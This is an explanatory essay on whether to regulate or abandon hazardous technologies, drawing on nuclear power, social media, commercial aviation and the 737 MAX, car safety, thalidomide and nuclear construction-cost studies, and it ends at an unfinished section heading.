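# Whether to regulate or abandon hazardous technologies

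## What regulating and abandoning a technology mean

Regulating a hazardous technology means keeping it in use under rules about how it is designed, how it is operated or who may use it, so that it does less harm. Abandoning it means stopping its development or use, everywhere or in one jurisdiction, for all users or for some. Nuclear power and social media are useful to compare because governments approached them in nearly opposite order. Governments controlled nuclear power closely before an industry existed, and several of them later closed their plants. They left social media largely alone until billions of people were using it, and have only recently begun to restrict it.

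The United States had a licensing system for nuclear power before there was a market for it. A 1946 law put all atomic development under the Atomic Energy Commission, and a 1954 law allowed the commission to license private companies to build and operate power plants, according to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The 1954 law also required the commission to promote the industry whose safety it regulated. Critics in the 1960s said its rules were too lax, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's *Our History*. Accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) then turned many voters and governments against nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, and the country had closed its plants by 1990.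 Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023. Taiwan's last reactor went offline in May 2025, when its 40-year licence expired, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). Italy and Taiwan have since begun moving back toward nuclear power.

Social media never had an equivalent of the reactor licence. Anyone with a server could open a network, and Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted. Facebook started at one university in 2004 and had a billion monthly users by 2012, and no authority had to approve its launch or the ranked feeds and recommendation systems it added later. The main American rule for children, a 1998 privacy law, required a parent's consent before a site collected data from anyone under 13, and for years platforms did little more than ask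 new users for a date of birth. Stricter rules came in the 2020s. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and in December 2025 Australia began requiring platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

### From warning labels to refusal

Most policies fall between leaving a technology alone and getting rid of it. The table lists measures roughly from lightest to heaviest, though a government can take several at once.

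| Measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform | Sellers disclose the danger and buyers decide | Health warnings on cigarette packets |
| Design standard | Makers build the protection in | Seat belts in new cars |
| Licensing | Nobody may operate without prior approval | Nuclear power plants |
| Ban on one use | Other uses stay legal | Lead in petrol |
| Ban on one group of users | Everyone else keeps access | Under-16s on social media in Australia |
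| Moratorium | Work stops until a date, or until stated conditions hold | Recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s |
| Phase-out | Existing installations close on a schedule | Germany's reactors |
| Refusal to develop | Nobody builds something that looked feasible and useful | Solar geoengineering |

A warning label leaves the choice with the buyer. A licence requires the operator to satisfy the authority before starting, whereas under most other rules the authority has to show harm before it can stop an activity. Measures further down the table make the technology unavailable to some people or to everyone.

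The recombinant DNA case shows how a moratorium can work. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that organisms carrying spliced genes might escape and spread. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, describes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) how the research stopped while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The pause was feasible because public agencies fund much of this kind of research and the researchers form a small, closely connected group. No catastrophe followed, but Parson cautions that this may have been luck, since experts knew so little at the time that their assessment may have been closer to a ritual than to a calculation.

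The last row of the table is a case of restraint, a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that people thought feasible and useful. One example in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance from particles in the upper atmosphere. The group puts the possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion, yet the countries with most to gain have not pursued it, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented research. Restraint can prolong the lack of evidence used to justify it. Opponents of geoengineering point out that it hasn't been shown to be safe, but this is partly because they have stopped even small experiments.

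The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. Australia's age limit regulates platforms, but for a 15-year-old it is close to abandonment. Rules can also make a technology so expensive that nobody builds it, which has the same effect as a legal ban, though how far this happened to American reactors is disputed. Proposals for advanced AI now fall in most of these rows, from disclosure duties to a complete halt.

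### The control dilemma

The timing of government action matters because of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now called the control dilemma. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

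Parson explains the mechanism by separating the knowledge a society needs about risks and their causes from the legal, political and administrative capacity it needs to act on them. An invention's effects show up only after firms have turned it into products and people have bought them and formed habits around them. But the same process creates firms, workers and customers with a stake in keeping things as they are. The benefits of an innovation also tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms come late and are spread thinly across everyone.

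Nuclear power shows the early side of the dilemma. In 1954 it was easy to control because there was no commercial industry to object, but knowledge was scarce. Regulators wrote rules against a large reactor accident that no American power plant had yet suffered, and experts fought through the late 1960s and early 1970s over emergency cooling systems, pressure vessels and the odds of a disaster. Small equipment failures set off the accident at Three Mile Island, in which about half of a reactor core melted. The NRC responded by putting much more weight on such failures, operator training and emergency planning. That suggests the earlier rules, though strict in some respects, did too little to address how accidents actually start.

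Social media illustrates the late side of the dilemma. By the time legislators seriously considered its effects on children, the platforms had billions of users, a large advertising business and a place in most people's social lives. Yet researchers still disagree about how large the harms are, although the dilemma predicts that they would be better understood by this stage. Parson offers one reason. He lists the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents among the risks that depend mainly on how people use a technology, unlike the toxicity of a chemical. Such risks take longer to understand. Controlling them also means regulating behaviour more than the product, which requires enforcement across millions of users and soon raises questions of liberty.

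Collingridge would also have put nuclear power on the other side, because reactors have all the marks he listed of an inflexible technology, including long construction times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Parson disagrees about the outcome. He thinks nuclear safety has been a success because strong control made up for weak knowledge, with technically competent organisations running a few sites under rules that almost everyone agrees should be strict. He concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved problems.

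The reactor closures in Italy, Germany and Taiwan give some support to both men. A government can count its reactors and order each one shut, which is more control than Collingridge's account suggests, but it then writes off plants that took years and a great deal of money to build. Social media is nearly the reverse, because a company can change a feed overnight at little cost, but a state that wants to keep one group of people off the platforms has to enforce the restriction on every phone. How hard a technology is to control therefore depends partly on when a government acts and partly on how many places the controls have to cover.

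Collingridge thought societies could respond to the dilemma, and most of his remedies were meant to limit the consequences of mistakes. He wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, to prefer many small units to a few huge ones, and to choose low fixed costs where they cannot tell what a correction would cost. They should also favour technologies whose errors can be detected quickly and make little difference to the final result. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but pay much less attention to this advice. One drawback of the advice is that using small, flexible units sacrifices economies of scale.

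### Three separate questions

People arguing about dangerous technologies often confuse three questions: whether the technology does net harm, whether rules could reduce that harm, and whether a ban would hold. The following sections take these in turn, because answering one doesn't settle the others. AI Impacts, which openly thinks the public is too hard on nuclear power, gives the example of Chernobyl. The accident was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as an argument for having no reactors at all. People also often make the opposite mistake, concluding that a technology must be tolerable because nobody could enforce a ban on it.

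A technology's net harm depends on its substitute, meaning whatever people would use in its place, with its own benefits and harms. Parson compares a United Nations estimate of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl with an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. On those figures, replacing the coal plants with Soviet-style reactors would save roughly 1,000 lives a year even if there were three Chernobyls a year, though Parson puts the saving in the thousands. With an older United Nations estimate of 10,000 deaths per accident, the reactors would kill far more people than coal. The comparison also leaves out abandoned land and uprooted communities. Still, it shows why a count of victims is little help in judging a technology until one knows the substitute. For social media the substitute is harder to identify, because it is whatever teenagers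 would otherwise do with the time.

A technology that now does net harm can still be worth keeping if a rule would remove most of the damage. With cars, for instance, manufacturers put millions of polluting vehicles on the road, a chemist in Los Angeles traced smog to their exhaust in the 1950s, and regulation then caught up over decades. Parson finds that rules work best when the harm is carried by a flow of material or energy that inspectors can measure and scientists already understand. They work less well for harms that depend on behaviour, and for technologies whose name covers too many different things. Attempts to ban cloning, for example, defined it so poorly that researchers could avoid the bans with the next advance.

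Whether a ban would hold depends on later voters, other countries, and anyone prepared to carry on in secret. AI Impacts concludes that social disapproval restrains a technology most reliably when it comes with enforceable rules, though it warns that some of its lessons are speculative. It also finds that such norms vary by place, so a power plant acceptable in France may be unthinkable in Italy.

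Taiwan's decision to abandon nuclear power began to weaken as soon as the phase-out was complete. In the month that the last reactor closed, the legislature amended the law on nuclear plants so that operators of old reactors could apply to renew their licences. That August, a majority voted in a referendum to restart the plant, but turnout was too low for the result to pass, as Berliner Zeitung recounts in *Kehrtwende bei der Atomkraft*. In November 2026, about 62% of voters backed an end to the phase-out policy, according to the preliminary count in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). Taiwan's economy minister has said the plant could restart in 2028 at the earliest.

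Italy's decision lasted much longer. Voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, after Fukushima, and the Senate did not pass a bill to allow its return until September 2026, by 81 votes to 51, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). The law does not yet authorise any reactors, but gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. The Estonian broadcaster ERR reports in *Itaalia andis rohelise tule tuumaenergia juurde naasmisele* that Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries, so Italians went on using nuclear power despite the ban at home.

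## How regulation makes a hazardous technology safer

Rules written before a technology is in wide use are partly guesswork, as American reactor regulators discovered at Three Mile Island. Regulators who have made a technology much safer have usually done so by correcting their rules. Something fails, somebody notices and reports it, investigators find the cause, and a regulator writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Inspectors then enforce the rule, and statisticians check whether the harm falls. The table shows who carries out each step for American airlines and what tends to prevent it.

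| Step | Who does it | What tends to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Crews, mechanics, air traffic controllers | The fault leaves no trace, or people get used to it |
| Reporting | Airlines, manufacturers, individual employees | Fear of punishment or lawsuits |
| Investigation | National Transportation Safety Board | Missing evidence, too few experts |
| Rule-making | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Cost, industry opposition |
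| Enforcement | FAA inspectors | Too few inspectors, reliance on the company's own staff |
| Measurement | Government and academic statisticians | Too few accidents, or several causes changing at once |

### Commercial aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner was approaching Dulles airport near Washington when its crew misunderstood a clearance from the controller, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no way to pass the warning on to pilots at TWA.

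The FAA ordered airlines to install equipment that sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. It also set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on warnings. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Near misses greatly outnumber crashes, so investigators can find a fault many times before it kills anyone. But since the reports are voluntary, an increase may only mean that people have become more willing to report.

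Aircraft crashes are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could freely criticise the FAA, which belongs to that department. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold evidence. But the board can only recommend rules, and the FAA has to weigh their cost. After a TWA jumbo jet exploded off Long Island in 1996, the board asked for changes to stop fuel vapour from igniting in the tanks, and the FAA issued its final rule nearly twelve years later.

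Certification applies the lessons of decades of accidents to new aircraft before they carry passengers. A manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new design meets standards shaped by those accidents, and the agency also has to approve the factory and each finished aircraft.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the chance that someone who boards a commercial flight will die. It fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The risk fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade. Barnett credits technology such as collision avoidance systems, better training, and the work of the FAA and the safety board. But he and Reig Torra documented the trend without testing explanations for it, so their figures don't measure how much regulators contributed.

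A single crash can now change the figures for a whole year. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 85 accidents in 2025, down from 95 the year before, and 4 fatal ones, down from 10. Yet deaths rose from 296 to 387, or from 65 to 78 per billion passengers, because one accident killed 260 people. In 2023, 72 people died, according to ICAO (2025). The 2025 rate is about one death per 13 million passengers, so even a bad recent year was about 35 times safer than the average year around 1970. The two series don't count exactly the same things, however. Averages over several years are a better guide. IATA (2026), the airlines' main trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

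Progress has been uneven between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 the risk per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the worst group than in the best. One reason may be that many governments do not finish their investigations. IATA found that only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met international obligations, and only 19% did in Africa, which has the highest accident rate. Completing reports is not enough, though, since Russia and its neighbours have the highest completion rate, at 81%, but the second-highest accident rate. ICAO's audits may explain this. They found that national authorities worldwide are weakest at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff, and carrying out inspections.

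### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification depends on technical knowledge that the manufacturer has and the regulator largely lacks. The FAA has therefore long authorised some employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf, and from 2009 it let Boeing select and manage these employees itself. In 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Death rates fell for decades while the FAA delegated this work, but delegation failed badly with the 737 MAX.

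Boeing wanted the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, to handle enough like earlier 737s that pilots would not need new simulator training. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's control surface by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds.

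The FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees, and Boeing never fully described the stronger version of MCAS to the agency's key officials. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. The transportation committee of the House of Representatives later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated malfunction and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

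In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. Investigators soon suspected the sensor and the software, and nine days after the crash the FAA reminded crews how to respond to such a malfunction. In December an FAA analysis estimated that about fifteen more MAX aircraft could crash over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157 people.

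Authorities around the world then grounded the aircraft, with China among the first and the United States among the last. This conditional moratorium lasted twenty months in the United States. Before the aircraft could fly again, Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors and activate only once, and pilots had to train in simulators after all. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS and restored the FAA's power to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf.

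Under delegation, the people who knew most about the aircraft worked under managers at the company that wanted it approved. Other countries' regulators relied heavily on the American certificate and so repeated the mistake. The MIT figures count both crashes against the worst group of countries, although the fault lay in an American design that the American regulator had approved.

### Cars

Car safety is a harder test of regulation, because there are too many crashes for a board to investigate each one and drivers contribute to most of them. American regulators rely on statistics instead. A federal database has recorded fatal crashes on public roads since 1975, and analysts at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) compare deaths in cars of the same model built just before and just after it gained a safety feature.

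Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked the design of the Chevrolet Corvair and the government's lax standards, and Congress created new safety agencies in response, as ABC17 News recounts. The first federal standards took effect in 1968. They required seat belts in new cars, which the industry had opposed, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor that draws lessons from older industries. But many people did not wear the belts, and in 1984 New York became the first state to require them to. In a Washington Post poll that year, 65% of Americans opposed such laws.

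Deaths on American roads fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2014, and were about 1.2 in 2024. It is hard to say how much of this decline was due to federal standards, because over the same decades engineers built safer roads, emergency medicine improved, and drunk driving became less acceptable. The death rate had also been falling since the 1920s, long before the standards existed.

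The most detailed attempt to isolate the effect of the vehicles is *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, by the NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane. He starts with the number of people who died and calculates how many more would have died without each safety feature. Suppose 381 drivers wearing seat belts die in frontal collisions, in cars that also have air bags and a steering column that gives way on impact. Earlier studies found that air bags cut the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3%, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Belts cut the risk by 42%, so without belts as well, 879 would have died. If the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, 1,000 would have died. The three features therefore saved 619 lives.

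Kahane applies this method to all the main safety features and estimates that they saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The largest gains came after states began to require people to wear the belts that manufacturers already had to install. The number of lives saved rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988.

Kahane admits that the method involves "a leap of faith", since nobody can identify the people who survived because of a particular feature. He also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the features. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who feel safer take more risks and endanger pedestrians. Any such effect would mean that the features saved fewer lives than Kahane estimates. Kahane also notes that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower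 speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

His figures still allow a rough estimate of how much safer vehicles and greater belt use contributed to the fall in the death rate. He estimates that, with the same drivers, mileage and roads, people in the average vehicle of 2012 were 56% less likely to die than in the late 1950s. Their actual death rate fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*. Vehicles and belts would therefore have left 44% of the original risk, and everything else must have cut that to 19%, a further fall of just over half. On this reckoning, vehicles and belts did about as much as roads, medicine and other changes in behaviour combined.

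Manufacturers fitted some safety features before a rule required them. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, a study of the federal standards from 1968 to 2019, attribute 63% of the net benefits to the requirements and the rest to voluntary adoption. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths and producing $17.3 trillion in benefits. But Simons and colleagues give $17.3 trillion as the total for required and voluntary features together, so the count of deaths probably includes both as well. Some companies may have acted early because they expected a rule, in which case the 63% underestimates the share due to regulation.

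The rules look like good value even if one counts only the required features and only economic losses, such as medical bills and missed work. On that basis, Simons and colleagues put the benefits at about $2.3 trillion and the costs at about $590 billion.

### Thalidomide

Sometimes a society abandons a product and later brings it back under regulation. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations, often shortened or missing limbs, in perhaps 10,000 children. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz connected the cases with the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that month. Lenz could make the connection fairly quickly because the malformations were otherwise extremely rare and appeared within months of exposure.

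The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the American distributor for better evidence of safety. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. Since 1962, Congress has required companies to get the FDA's approval first, to show in controlled trials that a drug works, and to report harmful side effects. The stricter tests also meant that new drugs took longer to reach patients. In the 1980s AIDS activists, many of them dying, pressed the FDA to allow earlier access to experimental treatments.

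Thalidomide returned to use after Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to a leprosy patient who could not sleep in 1964 and found that it relieved the painful inflammation the disease can cause. The FDA approved it for this use in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2006. In the United States, doctors, pharmacies and patients must register, and women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. In Brazil, where controls on its use for leprosy were looser, doctors continued to report babies harmed by the drug in the 2000s. Thalidomide is as dangerous to a fetus as it was in 1961, but doctors now know about the danger and can usually prevent exposure.

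### When learning from failure works

Regulators can learn from a technology's failures only if society survives them. Even the worst airliner crashes kill hundreds of people, and other flights continue the next day. Ideally, the lesson comes from an accident that kills no one. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air, and everyone on board survived. Investigators traced the accident to four bolts that were missing when the aircraft left the factory, and the FAA limited Boeing's production until its quality control improved. Regulators cannot learn this way from a technology whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

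Failures must also be frequent enough to show a pattern. Car crashes kill so many people that Kahane can estimate the effect of a steering column. Fatal airline accidents are now too rare to provide much information, which makes reports of near misses more valuable. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for harm from AI as well. Severe reactor accidents are even rarer than fatal airline accidents, so nuclear regulators must rely more on calculation.

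Investigators cannot study a harm that nobody can see or trace to its cause. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that infections caught on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths from Covid-19 between March 2020 and December 2022, roughly twelve times the number killed in airline accidents in 2025. Many of the dead had never been on the flight where the infection was caught, there was no wreckage to examine, and the deaths do not appear in the normal safety record. A common condition with many possible causes, such as depression among teenagers who use social media, is also much harder to trace than the malformations Lenz saw.

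Regulation also requires a remedy that leaves the product useful. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a seat belt does not stop a car from taking people where they want to go. Cigarette makers never found an equivalent. Filters and low-tar brands did little for health, partly because smokers inhaled more deeply.

### Captured regulators and hidden data

Regulation also needs somebody outside the industry who can act on what investigators find, and critics doubt that regulators stay independent. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation they want, which economists now call regulatory capture. A regulator needs the industry's expertise, its staff may hope to work in the industry later, and companies care far more about any given rule than the public does. The FAA, like the first American nuclear regulator, had a legal duty to promote the industry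 it policed, and Congress did not remove the FAA's duty until 1996. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX fits Stigler's argument well.

Companies can also keep a regulator from learning the facts, as the tobacco industry did. By the mid-1950s several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer or early death, and the companies' own research confirmed the danger. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the companies supported organisations that would call for more studies and paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The industry successfully lobbied for the first American warning labels, which appeared in 1966, to carry only a single mild sentence. Weaker federal rules then overrode stronger state measures. Oil companies behaved similarly. From the late 1970s researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly treated such forecasts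 as speculative.

These cases show that an industry can do terrible harm by delaying effective regulation for decades, but such efforts don't always succeed. Carmakers fought the seat-belt requirement and lost. Airlines and aircraft makers have had great influence over the FAA, yet the risk of flying fell by a factor of 39 in about half a century. They had their own strong reasons to prevent accidents, because crashes are impossible to hide and frighten away customers. Cigarette companies had less reason to prevent harm, because a customer could die of lung cancer decades after the first purchase, and nobody could prove which cigarettes were responsible.

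The difference in motives affects which rules work. Aviation regulators get people to speak openly by promising confidentiality and limiting the use of investigations in court. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents, and in 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years. Confidential reporting works when a company wants to find its own faults, but if it would rather hide them, regulators need the power to demand its records, and researchers need data the company does not control.

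## How safety rules affected the cost of nuclear power

Airline regulators made flying safer by adding rules after each failure, and people kept flying. American nuclear regulators took much the same approach in the 1970s, but utilities stopped ordering reactors. Most people agree that safety rules made the plants more expensive, but they disagree about how much the rules added to the cost and whether reactors would have been cheap without them.

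### A rule without a stopping point

A very large dose of radiation damages tissue directly, but this harm does not occur below a certain dose. Smaller doses can cause cancer many years later, and nobody has established a safe level for that. Regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. US nuclear facilities may expose a member of the public to at most 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year above background, while the average American receives about 0.62 rem a year from all sources, according to Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* The NRC estimates that 0.1 rem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Over 70 years that adds up to 7 rem, so each rem adds about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying of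 cancer.

The NRC also requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means reducing them further below the limit where they reasonably can. Under the linear model, every reduction prevents some harm, however small, so the model provides no basis for stopping at any particular dose.

Suppose 1,000 workers at a plant each receive 0.1 rem a year, or 100 person-rem in total. The operator can buy a series of protective measures, such as shielding or robots, each of which costs $100,000 a year and halves the remaining dose.

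| Measure | Dose avoided (person-rem a year) | Dose left | Cost per person-rem avoided | Cost per predicted death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | $2,000 | $4 million |
| Second | 25 | 25 | $4,000 | $8 million |
| Third | 12.5 | 12.5 | $8,000 | $16 million |
| Fourth | 6.3 | 6.3 | $16,000 | $32 million |
| Fifth | 3.1 | 3.1 | $32,000 | $64 million |

The dose never reaches zero, so an operator can always buy another safety measure. The only limit is that doses must be as low as "reasonably" achievable, and applying it requires a price for each unit of dose avoided. NRC guidance gives $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). At that price, the operator would stop after the second measure. But the NRC found that plants set their own benchmarks, usually well above its figure. A plant willing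 to pay $20,000 per person-rem would go on to the fourth measure. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Scientific American that in practice operators drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost."

The principle probably did reduce exposure. NRC records show that workers at an average American reactor received about 790 person-rem in 1980 and less than 100 a year in the 2010s. Under the linear model, that reduction prevents roughly one death per reactor every three years. But part of the decline has other causes. Doses were unusually high in the early 1980s because workers were installing equipment that the NRC had ordered after Three Mile Island, and plants later needed fewer repairs.

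ALARA covers routine exposure, but most of the expensive safety equipment in a reactor is meant to prevent or contain accidents. The same difficulty arises with accidents, because engineers can always imagine a less likely one to guard against. The NRC did not adopt numerical goals for accident risk until 1986, after it had approved construction of nearly all the reactors now running.

### From a new rule to a cancelled order

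New rules cost the most when they apply to a half-built plant. In March 1975, workers at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that burned through more than 1,600 cables, disabling much of one reactor's emergency cooling. Regulators reasonably wanted other plants to separate and protect their cables. In an unfinished plant, even a change that looks this modest means that engineers have to redraw the layout and crews have to tear out completed work while other crews wait. Inspectors then have to check everything again.

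Until a nuclear plant opens, the utility accrues interest on the money it borrowed to build it and earns nothing from the plant. If the utility spends $5 billion evenly over five years at 10% interest, it owes about $6.4 billion when the plant opens. If the same spending takes ten years, it owes about $8.4 billion. If it finishes in five years but waits five more for permission to operate, it owes $10.3 billion, more than twice what it spent on construction. American reactors that opened around 1970 had taken five or six years to build, while many that opened in the late 1980s had taken twelve or more, through a period of very high interest rates.

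The Shoreham plant on Long Island is an extreme example of how safety rules can affect the cost of nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a workable plan for evacuating the area around each plant. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no plan could work on a crowded island, and refused to take part in one. The plant's cost had grown from an early estimate of less than $100 million to more than $5 billion, and its owner gave it up without selling any power commercially.

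Utilities that watched such projects ordered fewer reactors, which also slowed learning. For many technologies, the unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If it falls 20% per doubling, three doublings roughly halve the cost. AI Impacts thinks nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of plants and discourage small-scale experiments with new designs. Builders then had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely, and high costs further reduced orders.

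Regulation was only one reason for the collapse in orders. Before 1973 American electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the oil crisis demand grew much more slowly, so utilities no longer needed many of their planned plants, coal or nuclear. They ordered 41 reactors in 1973, and eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the rest of the decade. Orders had already collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, though the accident made the reactors then under construction much more expensive.

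### The construction-cost studies

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. It compares overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if builders finished it overnight and paid no interest. The table shows the average yearly change in these costs after inflation, grouped by when construction began.

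| Country | Construction began | Change in overnight cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, finished before Three Mile Island | 1967–1972 | +23% |
| United States, finished after it | 1968–1978 | +5% to +10% |
| France | 1971–1991 | +2% to +4% |
| Japan | 1980–2007 | −1% to +1% |
| South Korea | 1971–2008 | −2% |

Lovering and colleagues concluded that nothing inherent in nuclear technology makes it more expensive over time. All the countries they studied had safety regulators, so regulation alone doesn't necessarily make costs rise sharply either. In France and South Korea, a few large organisations built the same designs repeatedly, whereas American utilities hired many different engineering firms, and the regulator had to review each custom design separately.

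Two groups of critics replied in the same journal the following year. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler accused Lovering and colleagues of choosing data selectively. They objected that the study included early demonstration reactors, whose high costs make later ones look cheaper, and left out interest. Gilbert, Sovacool, Johnstone and Stirling added that overnight costs hide delays and overruns, which are among the main financial risks of a nuclear project. Critics also questioned the South Korean figures, which the industry supplied without an independent audit. Lovering and colleagues answered that overnight cost is the right measure for comparing construction across countries with different interest rates. That is a fair defence, but overnight costs understate the damage from changing rules, much of which comes through delay.

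France is a useful test because, unlike the United States, it had one state utility, standard designs and stable regulation. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler estimated that the cost per unit of capacity more than tripled over the programme. He had no published costs for individual reactors, so he inferred them from the utility's yearly investment. In 2012 the French national audit office published the utility's own figures, which showed a much smaller rise, from about €1,070 per kilowatt for the first plant to between €1,370 and €2,060 for the last two. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) analysed the new figures and found that costs fell when builders repeated the same model and rose when they moved to a larger one.

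Studies that compare countries show where costs rose, but not which expenses were responsible. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) uses detailed American accounts to break the cost of a plant into materials, equipment, labour and supervision. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs such as engineering and supervision. The containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. In recent projects, labour productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry expected. Later plants of a standard design also cost more than the first, although costs normally fall as builders gain experience.

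Their breakdown is often read to mean that safety requirements directly caused about 30% of the increase, and that poor productivity and the management of construction sites caused most of the rest. But these categories overlap. An engineer's time documenting that a weld meets the rules counts as a soft cost, and a crew that waits for an inspector lowers productivity. The effect of regulation may therefore be more than 30%, but it is less than the full rise in soft costs.

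### The claim of a tenfold increase

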